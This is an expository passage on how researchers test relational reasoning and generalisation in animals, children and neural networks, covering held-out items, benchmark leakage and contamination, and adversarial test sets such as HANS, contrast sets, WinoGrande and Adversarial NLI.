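Spence's theory is also hard to refute with a single child, because nobody knows how quickly that child's two tendencies weaken with distance. Three of the four-year-olds stayed with the familiar square on the near test, which the theory doesn't normally predict. Kuenne suggested that the tendencies might have spread very little in two of them. The third had already passed the far test, and Kuenne accepted that this went against the theory.

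A study of wild hummingbirds shows why the details of a rival rule matter. In *Size is relative* (2022), Brown, Hurly and colleagues trained 16 birds with artificial flowers of 25 cm² and 9 cm², one of which held a much sweeter solution than the other. They then offered each bird two empty flowers, one of a familiar size and one of a new size. The table shows how many birds first visited the flower with the correct relative size, and how many should have done so under each of three rules. "Peak shift" is the effect in Spence's theory that moves the strongest response from 160 to 256.

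| Sweeter flower in training | Test pair | Observed | Relation | Peak shift | Familiar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm² | 25 and 64 cm² | 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 25 cm² | 4 and 9 cm² | 11 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 cm² | 25 and 64 cm² | 15 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 cm² | 4 and 9 cm² | 7 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The birds made the relational choice in 45 of 64 tests (70.3%), and Brown and colleagues conclude that they used the relation. The result counts against the rule "choose the familiar size", but it is much weaker evidence against Spence's theory. The peak-shift column gives random choice as the prediction when neither flower is the size that held the sweeter solution. But in Spence's own example of such a case, his theory predicts that the animal will prefer 100 to 62. The two middle rows may therefore fit his theory as well as they fit the relation, and the last row fits neither prediction.

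Brown and colleagues also report that the choices didn't differ significantly from the relational predictions. But their test compared only how the relational choices were spread over the four rows. Birds that guessed on every trial and made eight relational choices in each row would have fitted those predictions perfectly.

### Matching one relation to another

Relational match-to-sample is in effect an analogy test without words, in which the subject has to match one relation to another. After seeing two identical shapes, AA, it should choose BB over CD, and after seeing two different shapes, EF, it should choose GH over JJ. The correct pair shares no shapes with the sample, so the subject can't find it by matching shapes.

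*Discriminating the Relation Between Relations* (Fagot, Wasserman and Young, 2001) reports that two baboons learned a version with displays of 16 pictures that were either all the same or all different. They also succeeded when the samples contained new pictures. According to *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008), reducing the sample from 16 pictures to two made little difference to the two people who took the same test. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

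This is odd if the baboons had learned "same" and "different" as relations, because two pictures are the simplest case of either. Fagot and colleagues suggest that the baboons relied largely on the amount of variety in the display, which they measured as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the display taken up by picture i. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. With two pictures the values are 0 and 1. Removing pictures therefore leaves the "same" samples unchanged but makes the "different" ones much more like them, which would explain why only the "different" trials suffered. In a related experiment on telling the two kinds of display apart, Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, found that entropy described the baboons' answers better than several other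 measures.

The fit isn't exact. If the choice displays still had 16 pictures, their entropies were 0 and 4, so a sample with an entropy of 1 was closer to 0. A baboon that always chose the closest match would then have been wrong on nearly every "different" trial, but the baboons were wrong on about half of them.

Penn and colleagues argue that the task can't show a grasp of sameness, even in principle, because a subject can pass without comparing two relations. It can estimate the variety in the sample and then follow the rule "if variety is low, choose the display with low variety".

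Mixed displays offer a way to test this. In *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* (2013), Flemming, Thompson and Fagot taught eight baboons and eight people to match one set of four identical shapes with another, and one set of four different shapes with another. They then added samples in which the shapes were neither all identical nor all different, and gave rewards on these trials regardless of the choice.

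| Sample | Entropy | Choice with the closest entropy | Most common choice, baboons and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | same | same |
| AAAB | 0.81 | same | different |
| AABB | 1.0 | either | different |
| AABC | 1.5 | different | different |
| ABCD | 2.0 | different | different |

The second and third rows rule out choosing the display with the closest entropy. Flemming and colleagues conclude that baboons, like people, sort displays into two categories. But a baboon that judged how varied a display was, and treated anything above a low threshold as "different", would give every answer in the last column. The category was also less sharp than it looks in the table, since both species chose at about chance when the odd shape was at the beginning or end of the row.

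These baboons had already learned the task with only two shapes per display, in an earlier study by Fagot and Thompson. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* reports that six of 29 baboons reached 80% correct, after about two months and hundreds of thousands of trials. Five also learned a harder version, in which the wrong pair repeated a shape from the sample. After two triangles, for example, the choice might be between two squares and a triangle with a circle. A baboon that matched shapes would choose the triangle and circle, so each of these trials is a conflict item, like the adversarial items researchers write for language models.

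### Vision-language models and the choice between objects and relations

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of conflict to vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The model sees two sample pictures and is told that each is a "XXX". In one trial, both samples show a small, a large and a small object in a row, but one uses circles and the other triangles. The model must then say which of two new pictures is also a XXX. The relational match shows green squares in the order small, large, small. The object match reuses the circles and triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern.

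The label is a nonsense word so that its meaning can't suggest an answer, and the researchers rotated five such labels. They also ran each of the 729 trials twice, swapping the order of the two pictures, so a model that always answers "Image A" scores 50%. The table shows how often six of the models chose the relational match.

| Model | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
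| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3-2B | 50% | 46% |
| InternVL3-8B | 29% | 52% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 99% |

The three InternVL3 models differ mainly in size. The middle one had the lowest score, 29%, but it was at least responding to what the pictures showed, since it usually chose the matching objects. The smallest model scored 50%, which means it had no overall preference for either picture.

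In the larger open models, early layers represent pictures as similar when they share the same objects, while later layers represent them as similar when they share the same relation. When Minegishi and colleagues disabled the three components of Gemma-4-26B that contributed most to relational answers, the model's rate of choosing the relational match fell from 100% to 50% when it answered directly, but stayed at 100% when it reasoned step by step.

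Minegishi and colleagues treat these percentages as measuring preference, not accuracy. The prompt doesn't define XXX, so reading it as "made of these circles and triangles" isn't a mistake. Psychologists use similarly open questions with children. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* (2026), children see pairs of blocks that set off music, and can conclude either that one particular block causes it or that any two different blocks do.

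Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relational answer 43% of the time when it answered directly and almost every time when it reasoned first, so a low percentage is not evidence that a model can't use the relation. The preference also depends on the pictures. Among Anthropic's models that were below 100%, direct answers were relational 99% of the time when only the sizes formed a pattern, but 63% of the time when only the colours did.

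### Could variety explain the effect of more objects?

The number of objects per picture also affected how often the models chose the relational match. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 48% of the time with two objects, 23% with three and 67% with twenty. InternVL3-14B chose it 10% of the time with two objects and 83% with twenty. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that more objects make the relation easier to see and each object less distinctive.

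Baboons also did better with more pictures, so these models might be matching variety too. In the standard pictures, each sample contains only one shape, as does the relational match, while the object match mixes shapes. A model could choose the relational match because it is as uniform as the samples, and a mixture may be easier to notice among twenty objects than among two. Minegishi and colleagues checked for this cue by making the object match uniform in shape, and the results changed by less than two percentage points. However, they ran the check with three objects per picture, on six models that had all scored at least 89%. It doesn't show whether models such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose preference changed with the number of objects, rely on this cue.

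There are also reasons to doubt the variety explanation. The pictures use only three colours, three sizes and three shapes, so the entropy of any one of these attributes can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58, however many objects there are, whereas the entropy of the baboons' "different" displays rose from 1 to 4 as the number of pictures went from two to sixteen. Variety alone also doesn't readily explain why GPT-5.4-mini's percentage fell between two objects and three.

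The question is open, but a tester could settle it by giving both answer pictures the same mix of colours, sizes and shapes and changing only the order. For example, the patterns small-large-small and small-small-large both have an entropy of 0.92, so matching by variety would not favour either one.

Minegishi and colleagues' second task already removes variety as a cue. The two samples share only the number of objects, for example three red squares and three blue triangles. The relational match shows three green circles, and the object match shows five red squares. The objects within each picture are identical, so all four pictures have an entropy of 0. On this task, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%, although all three had reached 100% on the patterns. The models must have used something other than variety, but they didn't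 necessarily count. Five objects usually cover more of a picture than three, so a model could compare areas instead, unless the total area is the same in both answers.

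## What does success on held-out items show?

Success on held-out items rules out a memorised list, but what else it shows depends on exactly what was missing from the training data. Two small early experiments illustrate this, one with children and one with a neural network.

### The plural of "wug"

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko asked whether young children have a rule for English plurals or memorise them word by word. A child who says "witches" may have heard the word, so Berko used made-up nouns such as "gutch", whose plural no child could have heard. In the best-known item, the experimenter showed a picture of a bird-like animal, called it a wug, and then showed two of them for the child to name. Eighty children aged four to seven took the whole test, and another 14 answered half of the questions about word endings. Berko scored the children's answers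 against those of 12 adults.

| Noun | Correct plural | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| glass (a real word) | glasses | 91% |
| wug | wugs | 91% |
| lun | luns | 86% |
| tor | tors | 85% |
| heaf | heafs or heaves | 82% |
| cra | cras | 79% |
| tass | tasses | 36% |
| gutch | gutches | 36% |
| kazh | kazhes | 31% |
| niz | nizzes | 28% |

More than half of the children could say "glasses" but not "tasses", the plural of a made-up word that takes the same ending. If Berko had tested only real words, she would have credited those children with a rule they didn't have.

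Saying "wugs" is weaker evidence that a child has learned the plural rule than it looks, as Berko pointed out. The plural ending can sound like s or z, but English doesn't allow an s sound straight after a g, so a child who knows only that plurals end in one of those sounds will still say "wugs" correctly. After "cra", "tor" and "lun", both sounds are possible (compare "purse" and "purrs"), so the child has to choose. Most children chose correctly, and the rest repeated the singular.

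Nine invented nouns were enough to rule out memorised plurals, but many of the answers also fit a different rule. A child might be making sure that the word ends in an s or z sound. This gives "wugs" and "cras" but leaves "tass" and "niz" unchanged, because they already end that way. In fact, 62% of the children said "two tass", and "niz" had the lowest score.

### Four withheld facts

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested a neural network on questions about family relations that were held out of its training. He drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people in the same arrangement. The trees give 104 questions like "Who are Colin's aunts?", covering 12 relations such as father, aunt and nephew. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in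 another, which started from different random weights.

Correct answers to these four questions rule out both a memorised list and simple association. Hinton notes that the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer during training, but had appeared with other people. A network that named the person most closely associated with the one in the question would have been wrong, like a system that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia.

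However, four questions are very few. A network that had learned only the family, generation and sex of the right person would have at most three of the 24 people to choose from. With two candidates each time, guessing would get all four answers right once in 16 tries. The network may also have used the other family as a guide, because in every test case it slightly activated the person in the matching position there. To check this, a tester could withhold the same fact from both families.

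Later results were less flattering. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, report that networks of this kind typically made one or two errors with only four facts withheld, and that the 1986 network had trouble when more were missing. Their own method represents each person as a vector a and each relation as a matrix R, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Training adjusts the numbers until

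R · a ≈ b,

where b is the vector for the correct answer. Arithmetic on the last digit of a number, where 9 + 3 gives 2, shows why this can work for unseen facts. Place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The digit 4 is then at 144 degrees, and "add three" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which leads to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The same rotation works from every other digit. After training on 70 of the 90 facts of this kind, the method found an equivalent arrangement and got all 90 right. On the family trees, it got all 12 withheld facts right, even when these included both of Colin's aunts.

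### Levels of holding out

Holding out a fact makes sense only if the answer follows from something else the system could have learned. The plural of "wug" follows from a rule, and Colin's aunts follow from other facts about the family. But nobody can work out the capital of France by studying other capitals. For a relation like that, the tester has to supply a new fact, as with Ostrel and Veldria, and see whether the system uses it.

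Where the answer does follow, the tester can withhold more or less of the material:

| Missing from training | Example | Rival rule this excludes | Rival rule that could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some pairs of familiar things | Colin's aunt, when both people appear in other facts | A memorised list of pairs | Reverse a stored fact ("Jennifer's nephew is Colin") |
| The things themselves | The plural of "wug" | Memory of particular words | Make the word end in an s or z sound |
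| Longer chains of relations | Five family links, after training on two or three | A table of the chains seen in training | Count the generations and ignore the branches |
| A surface domain | Shapes that get darker, after shapes that get bigger | A rule that applies only to size | Use a cue in the answer options |
| A whole relation | "Minus two", learned from a few examples | A routine that works only for the trained relations | Reverse a trained relation ("plus two") |

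The vocabulary-disjoint split used for "is a kind of" belongs in the second row. Passing a test in one row doesn't guarantee passing every test in the row above.

Paccanaro and Hinton also tried adding new things and new relations to a trained system. They trained it on sums with the numbers 1 to 15, leaving out every fact about 10. They then gave it one fact, 10 + 1 = 11, and after a little more training it answered all the other questions about 10 correctly. Learning a new relation, "minus two", usually took at least four facts. In a real family tree of 49 people, the result depended on which fact they supplied. The system correctly placed a man who had been left out when it was given the person he had married, but it made five errors when it was given only one of his nephews, because an uncle can be related by blood or by marriage.

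Even a small overlap between training and test items may make a large difference. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, trained BERT to tell true analogies from false ones and tested it on analogies it hadn't seen. It scored between 56% and 59% on three sets of ordinary test questions, where guessing would give 50%, but 82% on a set of scientific and literary comparisons. In that set, a single comparison, such as the solar system and the atom, supplies several items, so BERT could learn from one item that the sun goes with the nucleus and use this in another. The gap may also have arisen because this set provided 63% of the data, or because its false items were made by random shuffling, whereas exam writers chose the wrong answers in the SAT set to mislead people.

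### Longer chains of family relations

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) turned Hinton's family problem into a reading test. In a typical story, Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd, and Boyd has a son called Jim. The system has to say how Brett and Jim are related (Brett is Jim's grandfather). This story has three links, and others have up to ten.

A program generated each family, chose a relation to ask about and picked the facts that imply it. Online workers then put short sets of facts into words, and the program joined their texts to make longer stories. The researchers withheld from training 20% of the workers' texts, 10% of the possible combinations of three or more links, and all of the longer chains. They trained systems on stories with two and three links, or two to four, and then tested them on stories with up to ten. Every system had seen all the basic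 two-link combinations, such as a father's father, because it needed them to work out longer chains.

The researchers also removed some obvious cues. They replaced names with random placeholders so that a name couldn't suggest the answer, and they gave the system the two people whose relationship it had to identify, without a worded question.

All the systems got steadily worse as the chains grew longer. The best was a graph network, which received the family facts as a diagram instead of reading the story. It was almost perfect on the withheld three-link combinations, while the systems that read text did much worse. The text systems' main difficulty was unfamiliar wording rather than combining family relations. When Sinha and colleagues used the same workers' texts in training and testing, and still withheld the combinations, the text systems came close to the graph network.

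The graph network's success was also narrower than it looked. In a second experiment, the researchers gave two- and three-link stories extra facts that aren't needed for the answer. "Side-route" facts give a second path between two people in the chain, "dead-end" facts lead away from the chain, and "unconnected" facts concern other people. The table shows the share of correct answers for three systems trained only on stories without these extra facts.

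| System | Plain stories | Side-route facts added | Dead-end facts added | Unconnected facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older text network | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| BERT with an LSTM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Graph network | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The graph network's perfect score on plain stories suggested that it had learned how to combine family relations. But a side route creates a loop in the diagram, and the network had not been trained on loops. It scored 0.98 after training on stories with side routes, so it could learn to handle them. The older text network did better with some of the extra facts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these facts included useful details, such as a person's sex.

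People found the test hard too. Online workers with limited time got over 70% right on chains of up to three links and between 40% and 50% on longer ones, while trained people with unlimited time got everything right.

These scores are old, but researchers still use the test. *PBEBench* (2025) gives the stories to current language models without first training them on the task, and reports fairly small differences between models. The two gpt-oss models, open models from OpenAI, did best with a medium amount of reasoning. With more, they more often failed to finish and gave no answer, which lowered their scores but doesn't show that they misunderstood the family. Nobody has controlled the length of the family chains in a language model's training text, so a ten-link story is a harder question but no longer tests whether the model can handle longer chains than it trained on.

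### Which combinations were missing

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways of holding out items within one test. The test, Procedurally Generated Matrices, consists of picture puzzles in the same format as RAVEN, with eight options for the missing cell of a grid. Each puzzle contains up to four patterns, each combining a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. In the pattern "progression, shapes, colour", for example, the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along a row or column.

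The researchers made eight versions of the training data, each missing a different element, and trained their best network on each one. The second column below shows its accuracy on new puzzles of the kind it trained on, and the third on puzzles that contain the missing element.

| What was new in the test puzzles | Puzzles like those in training | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the images | 63.0% | 62.6% |
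| Sizes or colours between the trained values | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Two familiar attributes together for the first time | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Two familiar patterns together for the first time | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| A new pattern made of familiar parts | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any relation in the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any relation in the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes or colours beyond the trained range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

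Guessing at random among the eight options gives 12.5%. A network that saw the options without the grid got 22.4% on the puzzles in the first row. The scores in the last four rows are therefore no evidence that the network that saw the grid applied the relation at all.

The network could combine familiar patterns in new ways, with some loss of accuracy. But it couldn't apply a relation it had used on the colour of lines to the colour of shapes. It seems to have learned "progression in the size of shapes" and "progression in the colour of lines" as separate skills, without a general idea of progression. The first row alone doesn't show this, because the network did equally well on new puzzles of a familiar kind.

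Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed in the last row because it couldn't properly perceive sizes and colours outside the range it had seen. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether it learned the relation. They also warn against comparing scores across rows, because some test sets may be harder than others. For example, the network solved 78.3% of single-pattern puzzles with lines but only 46.2% of those with shapes. Harder test puzzles can also explain a drop within a row, since every test puzzle contains the element left out of training, while the training puzzles contain a mixture of elements.

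The researchers then trained the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as solve it. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 56.3% on new combinations of patterns and from 27.2% to 51.7% on new combinations of attributes. It barely changed on new patterns, from 19.0% to 20.1%, and fell slightly beyond the trained range. This training helped the network recombine patterns it already knew, but not form new ones.

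These scores are also old, and they come from networks trained only on the test's own puzzles. The method is still in use, and *Slot Abstractors* (2024) tests a newer design on the same divisions.

### Facts that leak backwards

A tester can withhold an item and still leave its answer in the training data in another form. This happened with FB15k, a benchmark drawn from the public database Freebase. Systems had to complete a withheld fact by ranking about 15,000 possible answers, such as people and places. But the database often stored the same information twice, once in each direction. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives an example from WN18, a similar benchmark built from WordNet. If the training data includes the fact that "feline" is the broader term for "cat", a system can reverse that fact to answer the test question about the narrower term for "feline".

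In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen found that 80.9% of the test facts in FB15k, and 94% of those in WN18, joined two things that the training data already linked directly. They compared a simple model that used only these direct links with more elaborate models that learn a vector for each thing. They scored each model by averaging 1/rank of the correct answer, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. On FB15k, the simple model scored 0.779 and the best single vector model scored 0.555.

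Not every link is an exact reversal. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) counts only reversed facts and finds them for 70.3% of the test items in FB15k. The study also tested a rule that finds pairs of relations whose facts overlap heavily and uses one relation to answer questions about the other. On WN18, this rule ranked the correct answer first 96.4% of the time, more often than any vector model the study tested.

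The purpose of the task was to find facts missing from the database in both directions. Knowing that "broader term" is the reverse of "narrower term" doesn't help with that, though it is real knowledge about the two relations.

Toutanova and Chen repaired the benchmark by removing relations that duplicated or reversed others. The new version, FB15k-237, has 237 relations instead of 1,345, and none of its test pairs has a direct link in the training data. The vector models beat the simple one on this version. The repair may also have removed some fair clues. For instance, someone who lives in a city is likely to work there, and a real database could well contain one of these facts without the other.

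Scores fell sharply on FB15k-237. In *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Entity Neighbors and Deep Memory Network* (2018), a model called ConvE put the correct answer first for 55.8% of the questions in FB15k but only 23.7% in FB15k-237. The paper's improved version of ConvE scored 65.0% and 24.1%. Its lead over the original was about nine points on the old benchmark but less than half a point on the new one, so most of the apparent progress probably came from better use of the leak.

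### Models trained on the public internet

Hinton could withhold four facts because he chose every fact the network saw. A tester who gets a finished language model can't do this. The model has learned from a large part of the public internet, and the developer may not say which part. The training data may therefore contain the test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Berko's paper, for example, is online and prints both the question and the answer. A model that completes her sentence with "wugs" may be repeating a plural it has seen, which her test was meant to rule out, so the tester needs a noun that nobody has published.

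Searching the training data for exact copies, where a developer allows it, would miss some leaks. FB15k's training data included the test facts in reverse, though it had no exact copies of the test items. The answer to a public question about Colin's aunts could leak in the same way through a page that describes Colin as Jennifer's nephew.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much contamination can matter. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the items and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

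s = c + (1 − c)a.

A model that scores 80% with 30% of the answers memorised got only 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of the other items right. The tester rarely knows how many answers were memorised, but can write fresh items of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. With 200 items in each set, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about four points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be chance. The new items may also be harder, which the tester can check by giving both sets to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the public items appeared.

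A fresh item can still closely resemble the items a model trained on. All of Barrett's test puzzles were new images, yet accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 64.4% depending on which patterns the network had practised. If a puzzle-generating program has been public for years, a model may have trained on thousands of its puzzles, and a new one then tests only the first row of that table. Keeping items private stops a model from memorising the questions, but the answer to a private question about the capital of Australia is still in every atlas. The items may also stop being private once the tester has sent them to a company's servers.

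Real facts cause problems even in a carefully designed benchmark. In *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,245 small groups of facts about real people, places and things from Wikidata. The facts in each group form a loop, and the researchers trained a language model on all but one of them. In 60% of the 51 kinds of loop, the missing fact follows from the others. For example, if Sarah is the mother of both John and Jane, then John and Jane are siblings. For the other kinds, the researchers found no rule that gives the missing fact, so a correct answer there isn't evidence of deduction.

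The model in the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had learned from a great deal of text before this training. It may have known some of the missing facts from the start, including ones it could also have deduced. A tester can correct for this by asking the questions before and after the new training and counting only the improvement. Reporting the two kinds of loop separately would also help, because an equal improvement on both would suggest the model had learned something other than the deduction.

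Using invented people avoids the problem, since no earlier text describes how they are related. CLUTRR does this by assigning names at random for each story. But the story must then contain every fact the system needs, so the test also measures reading, and reading held back the text systems in 2019. A tester can separate failures of reading from failures to infer relations by first asking about relations that the story states directly. If a model correctly identifies Frank's father and Boyd's son but not how Brett and Jim are related, unfamiliar wording is a less likely explanation for the failure.

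## How are adversarial items made, and what do they show?

A held-out item is new to the system, but a rival rule may still answer it correctly. Testers write or select adversarial items because a rival rule, or an existing system, gets them wrong. They can write items that a suspected rule would get wrong, edit existing items so that the correct answer changes, or collect items that some system has failed. Collecting failures is the surest way to get a hard test, but the tester may not know why the items are hard.

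### Writing items against a suspected rule

A system that judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis can get many items right just by comparing the words. If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise, and the correct answer is "entailment". Baselines that see only one sentence can't detect this rule, because it uses both. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three versions of it, each with a case where it fails:

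| Accept the hypothesis if | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All its words are in the premise (word overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| It is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

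They expected systems to learn these rules from MultiNLI (MNLI). In its training data, 2,158 items support the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a system could still learn the rule with an exception for negation.

Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items. For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence patterns on which the rule gives the correct answer and five on which it doesn't, and a program filled in each pattern 1,000 times. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, because a system could otherwise reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. The table shows how four systems trained on MNLI did in 2019. Guessing would give 50% on each part of HANS.

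| System | MNLI | HANS items the rules get right | Word overlap fails | Unbroken run fails | Grammatical unit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's separate scores on the entailment and non-entailment items in HANS show that it answered "entailment" almost every time, although its overall average of about 55% looks like guessing. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they didn't make the same errors. Online workers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other items right, and three linguists got 97% overall.

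McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT had the grammatical information it needed to tell who did what to whom, but failed because it hadn't learned from MNLI to use that information when judging entailment. They base this on another study, which found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects.

A test like HANS must also include items on which the suspected rule gives the right answer. Otherwise a system could pass by doing the opposite of the rule. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports a similar case. Its fine-tuned baseline answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, but with a graph of each sentence's meaning added to the text, the model answered "non-entailment" on about 87%. Half the items are entailments, so the first model could score at most about 55% and the second about 63%. If the test had included only items on which the rule gives the wrong answer, the second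 model would have looked like a great improvement.

### Changing an item so that its answer changes

Testers don't need to suspect a particular rule if they can change an item slightly and reverse its answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts do this for ten datasets, and they call a group of such variants a contrast set. One dataset tests the relation "happened before". An original item reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. Almost everything else stays the same, including any accidental cues, so a system that relies on those cues gives the same answer to both versions.

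Scoring the versions of a question together is stricter than averaging their scores. For example, one pair could be "Is Sydney the capital of New South Wales?" (yes) and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" (no). A system that uses only the city gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right. Over many such pairs, it averages 50% but never gets both questions in a pair right.

The pair score can also help show whether a system has a habit of this kind. If a system gets a share p of the original items right and a share q of the edited ones, and its errors are independent, it should get both right in about p × q of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues tested a program that works out which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but if the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs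 to "demanded". The program scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited sentences. If its errors were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. Like Gardner and colleagues, we can interpret this shortfall as a sign that the program often decided from the words before the phrase and ignored what the phrase said.

On the "happened before" items, a system from the time scored 73.2% on the originals and 63.3% on the edited versions, and got every version right in 40.6% of the sets. Some sets contain several edited items, and a larger set gives a system more chances to make a mistake, so the percentage of fully correct sets isn't comparable across datasets.

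The edited items may also be harder. To check, the researchers answered items from four of the datasets, leaving out anyone who had written them. Their scores fell 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited versions, while the systems' scores on the same datasets fell 4.6 to 15.2 points. The largest human drop was on a dataset about working out what a pronoun or name refers to. The system's score fell 15.1 points there, so difficulty could explain nearly half of that fall. The researchers didn't run this check on the "happened before" items.

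Rewording a question without changing its answer is a much weaker test than making an edit that changes the answer. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 24 versions of each question, with changes such as paraphrases and stray characters. The models' accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently they answered, so a model that does well on a task usually also answers consistently when its questions are reworded. But a system that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent under rewording too, and fails only when an edit changes the correct answer to "no".

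### Collecting items that systems fail

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used a program to find hard items. Its questions follow the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. By 2019, language models had scored about 90% on versions of the original set, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models were using shortcuts.

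Online workers wrote about 77,000 new questions in pairs like this one. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers kept 53,000 that had a clear answer which the words around the pronoun didn't give away. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these questions and used it to turn the other 47,000 into vectors. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these vectors and had each one predict the answers to the rest. They then removed up to 500 questions that at least 75% of these predictions got right, starting with the easiest. They repeated this until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal. About a quarter of the questions remained.

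The filter removed a question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Matching the pleasant word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved gives the answer, but a person might also reason that the monkey loved the balls because they were exciting. The filter kept a question in which Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Matching the tone of the words doesn't help there. The filter removes whatever is easy to predict from RoBERTa's vectors, whether or not the easy way of answering is a bad one.

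Filtering can also undo the benefit of writing questions in pairs by removing one question and leaving the other, which a tester then can't score as part of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions had lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half.

People can also look for failures. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed online workers a short passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a hypothesis that a live model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model got a hypothesis wrong, two other people checked it, and if they disagreed, a third decided. The researchers then trained a stronger model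 on the results and repeated the process, using BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. The test sets contain only errors that the checkers confirmed.

One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer intended the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction, but the model labelled it an entailment. Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer.

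### Do such items measure the relation or one system's mistakes?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a test made from one model's failures rewards other models for being different from it, even if they aren't better. Suppose there are 1,000 valid items, and the 100 that system A gets wrong become the test. System B also gets 100 wrong, but a different 100. System C gets only 50 wrong, all of them among A's failures. On the test, A scores 0%, C 50% and B 100%. On the full set, C is the best at 95%, while A and B tie at 90%. The test also leaves out every item A got right, so it wouldn't show whether B had trouble with those.

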